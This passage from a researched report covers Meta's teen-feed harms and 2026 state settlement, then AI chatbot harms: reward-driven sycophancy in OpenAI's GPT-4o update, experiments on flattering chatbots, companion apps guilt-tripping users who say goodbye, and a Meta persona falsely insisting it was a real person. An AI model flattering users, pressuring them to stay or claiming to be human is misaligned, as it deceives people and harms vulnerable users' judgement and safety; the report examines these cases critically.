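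Section 230 may still be an obstacle. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, Goldman says that it can block claims under state law, possibly including Santa Clara's, but not federal prosecutions. Rhode Island's complaint has two ways around it. The state accuses Meta of helping to "create, refine, and distribute" the advertisements, which follows the reasoning that worked in *Bouck*. It also accuses Meta of misleading the public about its efforts against fraud, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The second claim looks stronger because it concerns Meta's own statements, regardless of who wrote the scams. The 1998 act should not block the complaint either, since it applies to class actions by private parties.

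A loss could cost Meta far more than the $1 billion it had allowed for. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay that state $25 billion, in a case where a jury had found that Meta misled consumers about data privacy.

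## Social media feeds and teenagers

The software that picks advertisements on Facebook and Instagram has a counterpart that picks posts. When a teenager opens Instagram, this second recommender system collects posts she could see. From what she and similar users did in the past, it estimates how likely she is to like each one, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* that Meta's staff have chosen, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring post first:

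score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

An *engagement-optimised* feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to react to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's 2018 formula gave a like 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. Suppose the system predicts a 20% chance that a girl will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that she will write a substantial comment. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post mocking a classmate's looks has a 5% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a substantial comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55 and ranks above the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the formula counts only her likely reactions and not how she will feel afterwards.

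Advertisements appear between the posts, so every extra minute a user spends scrolling gives Meta more space to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Advertising revenue was therefore about 19 cents a day for each of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users. A few more minutes from one teenager earn the company almost nothing, but if revenue rises in proportion to time spent, a 1% increase in time across all users is worth about $2.5 billion a year.

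The way feeds rank posts accounts for some of the time users spend on them. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that when they moved some adult users to a chronological feed, with Meta's cooperation, those users spent markedly less time on Meta's apps. Meta therefore has a commercial interest in keeping the ranking, but less than its whole income from teenagers is at stake, since most of them would still use a chronological feed.

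### What Meta's own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents, as Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues recount at Gizmodo. The ones that caused the most alarm came from Instagram's surveys of teenagers. Among girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

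Surveys like these cannot establish that Instagram causes harm, because a girl may blame it for misery that began at school. An experiment can test for cause, and Meta had already started one, called Project Mercury. It began in late 2019, according to Firstpost, and in 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes this result, which comes from internal documents quoted in a court filing by school districts suing Meta.

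Meta called off further work and did not publish the results. Stone said the method was flawed. Fast Company reports that he objected to "expectation effects", meaning that people who think Facebook is bad for them may say they feel better without it because they expected to. This is a real weakness, because participants know they have stopped using the app. Inside the company, one researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared silence about the results to tobacco companies withholding their cancer research.

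A flaw of this kind would normally be a reason to run a better experiment. Later in 2020, Meta helped academics run larger deactivation experiments and gave up the right to restrict their findings, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. This makes it harder to believe either that Meta thought deactivation studies were worthless or that it wanted to suppress all of them. Michael Wagner, who independently assessed the collaboration, thought that Meta had "set the agenda" but called the studies rigorous.

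The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. This may have been literally true, because the company's most relevant experiment measured how a week off Facebook affected users on average, not how Instagram affected 14-year-old girls. But Meta's answer left that experiment out. By the end of 2020, Meta could have known that many girls blamed Instagram for feeling worse about their bodies, and that people in the experiment felt better after a week off Facebook. It could not have known how much Instagram harmed a typical teenager, and ending the project made it less likely to find out.

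*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes an internal project to hide the number of likes on posts, which Facebook and Instagram introduced in November 2019 to relieve teenagers' stress about how many they got. The Wall Street Journal reported that hiding the counts had not improved teenagers' overall well-being in tests. In 2021 Instagram let users hide the counts but left them visible by default. The weak result is a good reason not to force the change on everyone, but it explains less well why Meta did not make it the default for teenagers, the group it had designed the change for.

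### What came out at the trials

Four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and accused it of hiding research on addiction. Jurors heard of one document that said young users "are the best ones" and another that said teenagers were "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). These short phrases are weak evidence, since people in many businesses talk about hooking customers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified more specifically that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for checking users it suspected of being under 13, even though it was very good at detecting fake accounts, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. If he is right, this harm stayed unaddressed partly because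 nobody at Meta was required to measure it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's safety record. When lawyers raised evidence that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety, he said it was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). Senior reviewers at NASA also saw only part of the evidence, but Vaughan found no plan to withhold the rest from them. If Instagram's staff chose to keep the data from Mosseri, his ignorance is a poor defence for the company.

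At a separate trial in Tennessee, Meta's witnesses argued that caution was reasonable. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a data analyst said user research should stay internal because outsiders had misrepresented it after what the article calls a "famous leak". A safety executive could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The analyst has a point, because headlines about the 2021 slides often omitted that the 32% referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. But secrecy kept the research from scientists who could have corrected the headlines.

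### How much harm do feeds do?

The experiments that Meta ran with academics before the 2020 US election are among the largest on how social media affects emotional well-being. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, and it seemed to come mainly from women under 25. The participants were adults, so the results provide little direct evidence about 13-year-olds.

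Large surveys of teenagers also find small associations. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Studies that follow the same children over time have had conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children and reported in 2025 that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

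Researchers disagree about whether experiments show that cutting down on social media improves mental health. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of these experiments in 2024 and concluded that cutting down had no reliable effect. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* replies that he miscalculated effect sizes, used wrong sample sizes and included experiments that had failed, and that correcting these errors would reverse his result. A supplement by Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, *Effect Size Calculations for The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis*, argues that even his uncorrected figures undermine his conclusion. Rausch and Haidt, researchers at New York University, are not neutral, since they are the best-known advocates of the view that social media harms the young. But their objection to mixing unlike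 studies is sound. Giving up an app for a day may produce little except craving, and averaging that with the effects of a month's abstinence can hide a benefit.

Much of the disagreement is about what a small average effect means. If leaving Facebook changed nothing for nine people in ten and improved the tenth person's mood by 0.6 standard deviations, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations. Yet the tenth person would make a large move, from the middle of the group to about the 73rd percentile. Experiments on individuals may also miss harms that depend on everybody using the same app. A girl who quits alone loses touch with classmates who still use it, but she might be better off if the whole class quit.

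The two sides also partly answer different questions. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that Haidt and Rausch separate the "product safety question" (whether ordinary use is safe for an individual adolescent) from the "historical trends question" (whether social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s). They regard the first as settled in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. Sceptics have a stronger case on the second. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Meta's responsibility depends mainly on the first question, since a product can injure some users without changing national statistics.

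Lost sleep is a less controversial harm. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues found that young people fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less on nights when they used their phones more than usual, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026). Because the study compared each person's own nights, the result can't be explained by poor sleepers using phones more in general, though a bad day could still cause both heavier phone use and worse sleep.

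Overall, the evidence suggests that social media feeds harm teenagers slightly on average, and probably harm some much more. Meta could therefore honestly disagree with strong measures such as closing the app at bedtime, but hardly with minor ones such as muting notifications at night. Its conduct towards Haidt also went beyond scientific disagreement. According to unredacted documents summarised in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta set an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" him, while rebuffing staff who wanted to study teenagers' health.

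### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026, juries began to hold social media companies financially liable for harm to young users. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. In New Mexico, another jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its apps were for children and set penalties of $375 million, equal to about 16 hours of the company's 2025 revenue. Meta disputed both verdicts. The precedent mattered more than the sums because thousands of similar claims were pending.

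Meta had more to lose in the Oakland trial. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. The four states wanted closer to $200 billion, according to *Meta Agrees to Limit Teens' Time on Facebook and Instagram* (MacRumors, 2026), which cites Reuters. Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

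PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the court documents. Meta must pay about $12.2 billion, nearly all of it in ten yearly instalments, and will owe another $5 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. Meta's own figure of $18 billion seems to include a separate deal with Texas. The maximum of $17.2 billion is about 8.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The guaranteed instalment is about $1.17 billion a year, which Meta takes in over roughly two days and which is about a sixth of what its staff thought higher-risk scam advertisements brought in each year.

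In return for an end to the states' claims, Meta accepted rules for users under 18, which it must introduce over the following months:

- A default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram together, and a block from midnight to 6am. Only a parent can loosen either.
- No notifications at night or during school hours, with exceptions such as direct messages in school hours.
- Hidden like counts by default and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters.
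- The option of a feed in order of posting, without personal recommendations, and of turning off autoplay.
- Better checks to identify teenagers and remove children under 13.

Neither messages nor videos of 22 minutes or longer count towards the two hours. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

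Meta presents the settlement as a continuation of earlier work. Meta (2026) points to Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024 with automatic protections, and says that it "partnered" with the attorneys general to set a new industry standard. Teen Accounts preceded the trial but launched almost a year after the states sued. The hidden like counts are more revealing, because Meta had the feature in 2019 but agreed to make it the default for teenagers only when it was facing a jury. Technical difficulty cannot explain that seven-year delay. However, the settlement does not prove that Meta came to believe in the measure, since defendants often accept terms they think are useless in order to end a dangerous case.

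### Whether the settlement changes the incentive

The settlement payment alone gives Meta little reason to change its behavior. The payment is the same whatever Meta does next, so it doesn't change how much of a teenager's time is most profitable for the company. A payment that grew with the time teenagers spent, or with the number who reported harm, would give Meta a financial reason to reduce them. Investors seem to have taken the cost calmly. Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter, and its shares still rose by as much as 7% after the results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Revenue had beaten expectations, though, so the rise did not reflect only investors' view of the settlement.

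The time limit does change the incentive, because Meta can earn nothing from short videos once a teenager has reached it. But few teenagers will reach it. Hale and her colleagues applied the settlement's rules to records of American teenagers' phone use, and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in November 2026. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers. The night block would have affected 77.8% of those who used Meta's apps, but it would have removed only ten minutes of use on affected nights. Meta will therefore use the feed to compete for most teenagers' time much as before.

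Béjar objects that the settlement limits how much time teenagers spend on the platforms but not what they see there. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he compared it to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, and he wants Meta to deal with what its recommendations do to teenagers. The option of an unpersonalised feed partly meets this objection, because that feed doesn't use the engagement formula. Its effect depends on how many teenagers choose it, and optional tools have a poor record. At the trial, a lawyer for the states emphasised how few young users had taken up Instagram's prompts to take a break, an emphasis Mosseri disputed, according to Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). The new rules require Meta to remind teenagers of the unpersonalised feed every 90 days, unless they switch the reminders off. Jennifer King of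 Stanford University notes in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that the settlement still allows infinite scroll, which removes the natural stopping point at the bottom of a page.

Meta argues that it cannot solve the problem alone because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The phone records partly support this: Meta's apps made up only 19.7% of the teenagers' time on the five largest platforms, and a two-hour limit across all five would have affected 63.1% of the teenagers. Scam advertisements likewise moved to other countries when Taiwan shut them out. Meta's argument is a good one for industry-wide rules, but a weaker excuse for the years before 2026, when Meta could have hidden likes or muted notifications without losing many users to TikTok.

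The states receive the last $5 billion of Meta's settlement only if its rivals Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits and the most profitable of them make matching payments. Otherwise Meta keeps the money. If the rivals do join, Meta's night block widens to 10pm–7am and its daily limit falls to one hour per app. The combined limit for Facebook and Instagram stays at two hours, so the lower limit affects only teenagers who spend more than an hour on one of them. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the arrangement a "bounty" for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. She also worries that private deals let officials obtain restrictions on speech that the First Amendment might not allow them to pass as laws.

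TikTok has since made a cheaper deal. In September it agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to follow if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's commitments on product design weaker than Meta's. If other states accept similar terms, TikTok may never take on obligations equivalent to Meta's. In that case, Meta would keep the $5 billion and its stricter limits would not take effect.

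Future lawsuits may put more pressure on Meta than the settlement does. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and Florida is still in court after its attorney general said the other states had settled for "peanuts". In July 2026, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications in its preliminary findings on addictive design. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. A company can reduce that risk by changing its design.

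An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to raw data and internal documents. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. If the foundation runs a long experiment on teenagers' feeds, it could measure what Meta stopped trying to measure in 2020.

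## Companion chatbots and flattering assistants

Training a chatbot on users' reactions changes the text it writes, whereas a feed only selects from posts that other people wrote. This training can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy matters most when people bring their private troubles to a chatbot. Some use *companion chatbots*, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others confide in a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

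After training a language model on huge amounts of text, developers refine it with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). How developers weight these signals can determine whether the model flatters people.

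A simplified score with two signals shows why. Let *q* be an answer's quality as experts would judge it, *a* the share of users who would approve of it, and *w* the weight on approval:

score = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w* × *a*

Suppose a man asks an assistant if he was right to stop speaking to his sister over a small debt. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8, and 50% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.6, and 90% would approve. Each answer's score is a weighted average of quality and approval, where *w* is the weight on approval. If *w* is 0.25, the frank answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675, so training favours frankness. If *w* rises to 0.4, the scores become 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. A modest increase in *w* can therefore produce a flattering assistant even if its developers never wanted one.

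Companies may also find that flattery sells. People enjoy agreement and warmth and come back for them, so the trait that harms users can be the reason they like the product. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on users returning. A company that sells an assistant for a flat monthly fee has a slightly different interest. It pays for the computing power that each extra message uses, so it gains less from long conversations than from customers who keep renewing.

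### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the release, engineers compared a handful of candidate versions by A/B testing them on small groups of users. The best performer was called HH internally. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). HH also did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for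 it in 2022.

Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and warned that it felt off. Accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the problem before the release. Either way, managers had to choose between good figures and the team's impression, and they released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

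OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent Monday and part of Tuesday restoring an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

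OpenAI took only four days to replace the update, which counts against the idea that it would keep any flattery that raised usage, though public ridicule had also given it a strong reason to act. Its choice of replacement is harder to defend. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than older versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, which were real and had nothing to do with flattery. But hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that Altman himself considered too flattering.

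OpenAI knew of the danger in general, but it could not have known how many users it was harming because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company in 2020, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." That year she tested the OpenAI model that Replika was using and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders.

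Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Neither the count nor the estimate can establish how many crises ChatGPT caused, since some users would have had one anyway.

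In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared the two found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

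OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. Often they do, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. HH had ranked first by return rate.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Few ChatGPT users will have a crisis like those the Times described, but experiments on ordinary people have found smaller effects that could reach many more users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

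The team also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of them. Of the answers that took a clear side, 47% approved, so the typical model explicitly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten.

In the experiment closest to everyday use, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's conduct or to disapprove of it. People who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

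This experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving one making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. In another of their experiments, participants who believed the advice came from AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but flattery swayed both groups just as much.

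In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while the rest used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with other people, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

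A difference of 0.19 points is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year. A separate experiment is more useful for judging companies. In it, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. A company that stops flattering therefore gives up something most people like. But about 45% chose one of the other two, so the loss should be limited, particularly if competitors have to stop as well.

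### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

OpenAI had evidence about heavy use a month before it released HH. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. There were nine groups, and each used one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

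Averaged over all nine groups, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users, but the advantage shrank among those who talked for longer. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

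The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions they registered in advance, which also concerned voice and topic. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have used the chatbot more as a result. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial reveals little about people who talk to it for hours.

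Heavy chatbot users may already differ from other people, a problem that a deactivation experiment, like those on Facebook, avoids. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and they met more people in person. Their general well-being did not change significantly.

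Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed into ChatGPT. Part of the loneliness may come from the convenience of asking a chatbot, which making it less flattering would not change. Meta's objection about expectation effects applies here too, but it is a less complete explanation because participants reported more meetings as well as better feelings.

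Companion chatbots can help people who are already isolated. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came from feeling heard. Earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt better than those who did not. However, one experiment found that texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow participant relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

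Long-term use looks less promising. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and a survey cannot rule out that unhappy people kept their companions for longer. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), heavy, dependent use is riskiest for people with little human support, who are also among those a companion can help most.

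A company can honestly believe that its companion chatbot does some good. That belief justifies offering the chatbot, and perhaps making it warm, but not adding features that serve only to keep a person talking.

### Apps that discourage goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said goodbye. Two people checked every reply to the goodbye for pressure to stay. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret and some pretended to hold the user back physically.

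| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, while people who got more forceful replies often stayed out of anger. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

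Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for the other companies. It is less clear that those companies planned the behaviour. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction may give clingy replies to a goodbye even if no one designed it to. A company could still find the problem by running the same test on its own app.

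The company's incentives are mixed. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. A company that cares about keeping its customers for another year might therefore drop the tactics, but one that judges a design by minutes per session would see only that people stayed longer.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

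Horwitz obtained an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and described it in two Reuters articles in August 2025. It ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable behaviour by Meta's chatbots for the staff and contractors who built and trained them. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

These rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They included sample lines, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, because no policy required chatbots to be accurate. They did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person.

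Written rules can normalise a harm faster than experience does. NASA's engineers moved their limit for acceptable O-ring damage only after several O-rings had been damaged, and they had to argue for it each time. Once a rulebook lists romance with a child as acceptable and gives examples, a contractor who rates such a reply is only applying the standard, and considers whether a particular sentence falls within the limit rather than whether a chatbot should flirt with children at all. Because three departments signed the rules, each reader can also easily assume that someone else has considered that question.

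Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. A general permission with several worked examples is hard to explain as a mistake, although a lawyer who approves 200 pages may not have studied each one. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Meta removed the passages in the same month that Reuters asked about them, so no technical obstacle had prevented it from removing them earlier.

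According to the articles, current and former employees said the loose rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two people said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Zuckerberg has argued publicly that most people have fewer friends than they would like and that chatbots will probably add to human relationships without replacing them.

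Meta's rules on adults had consequences too. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had been confused since a stroke. In March 2025 he messaged "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona, on Facebook. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set out to visit, fell on his way to the train and died of his injuries three days later.

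The fall was an accident, and a notice at the top of the chat had stated that AI generated the messages. But he had asked the chatbot several times if it was real. His daughter Julie did not object to the chatbot telling him what he wanted to hear, but she asked, "why did it have to lie?" A rule against claiming to be human would cost Meta little, and lonely users could still have a chatbot's companionship. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas still claimed to be real and suggested meetings. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

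### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company said it prominently tells users its characters are not real people and has safeguards for children. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write.

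Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. It could have done this from the beginning, but did so only when it faced lawsuits and new laws. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, so the settlement leaves open whether the chatbots caused the alleged harms.

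Section 230 has protected Meta from many claims over other people's posts and advertisements, but according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots. The reasoning resembles the *Bouck* ruling on Meta's advertising tools, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. A company might still argue that a user who wrote a character's personality had provided part of the content. Trial court rulings do not bind other courts, so the question will remain open until appeals courts decide it.

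OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue it. The best-known private case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The first point deserves weight, but OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, where a distressed person most needs them.

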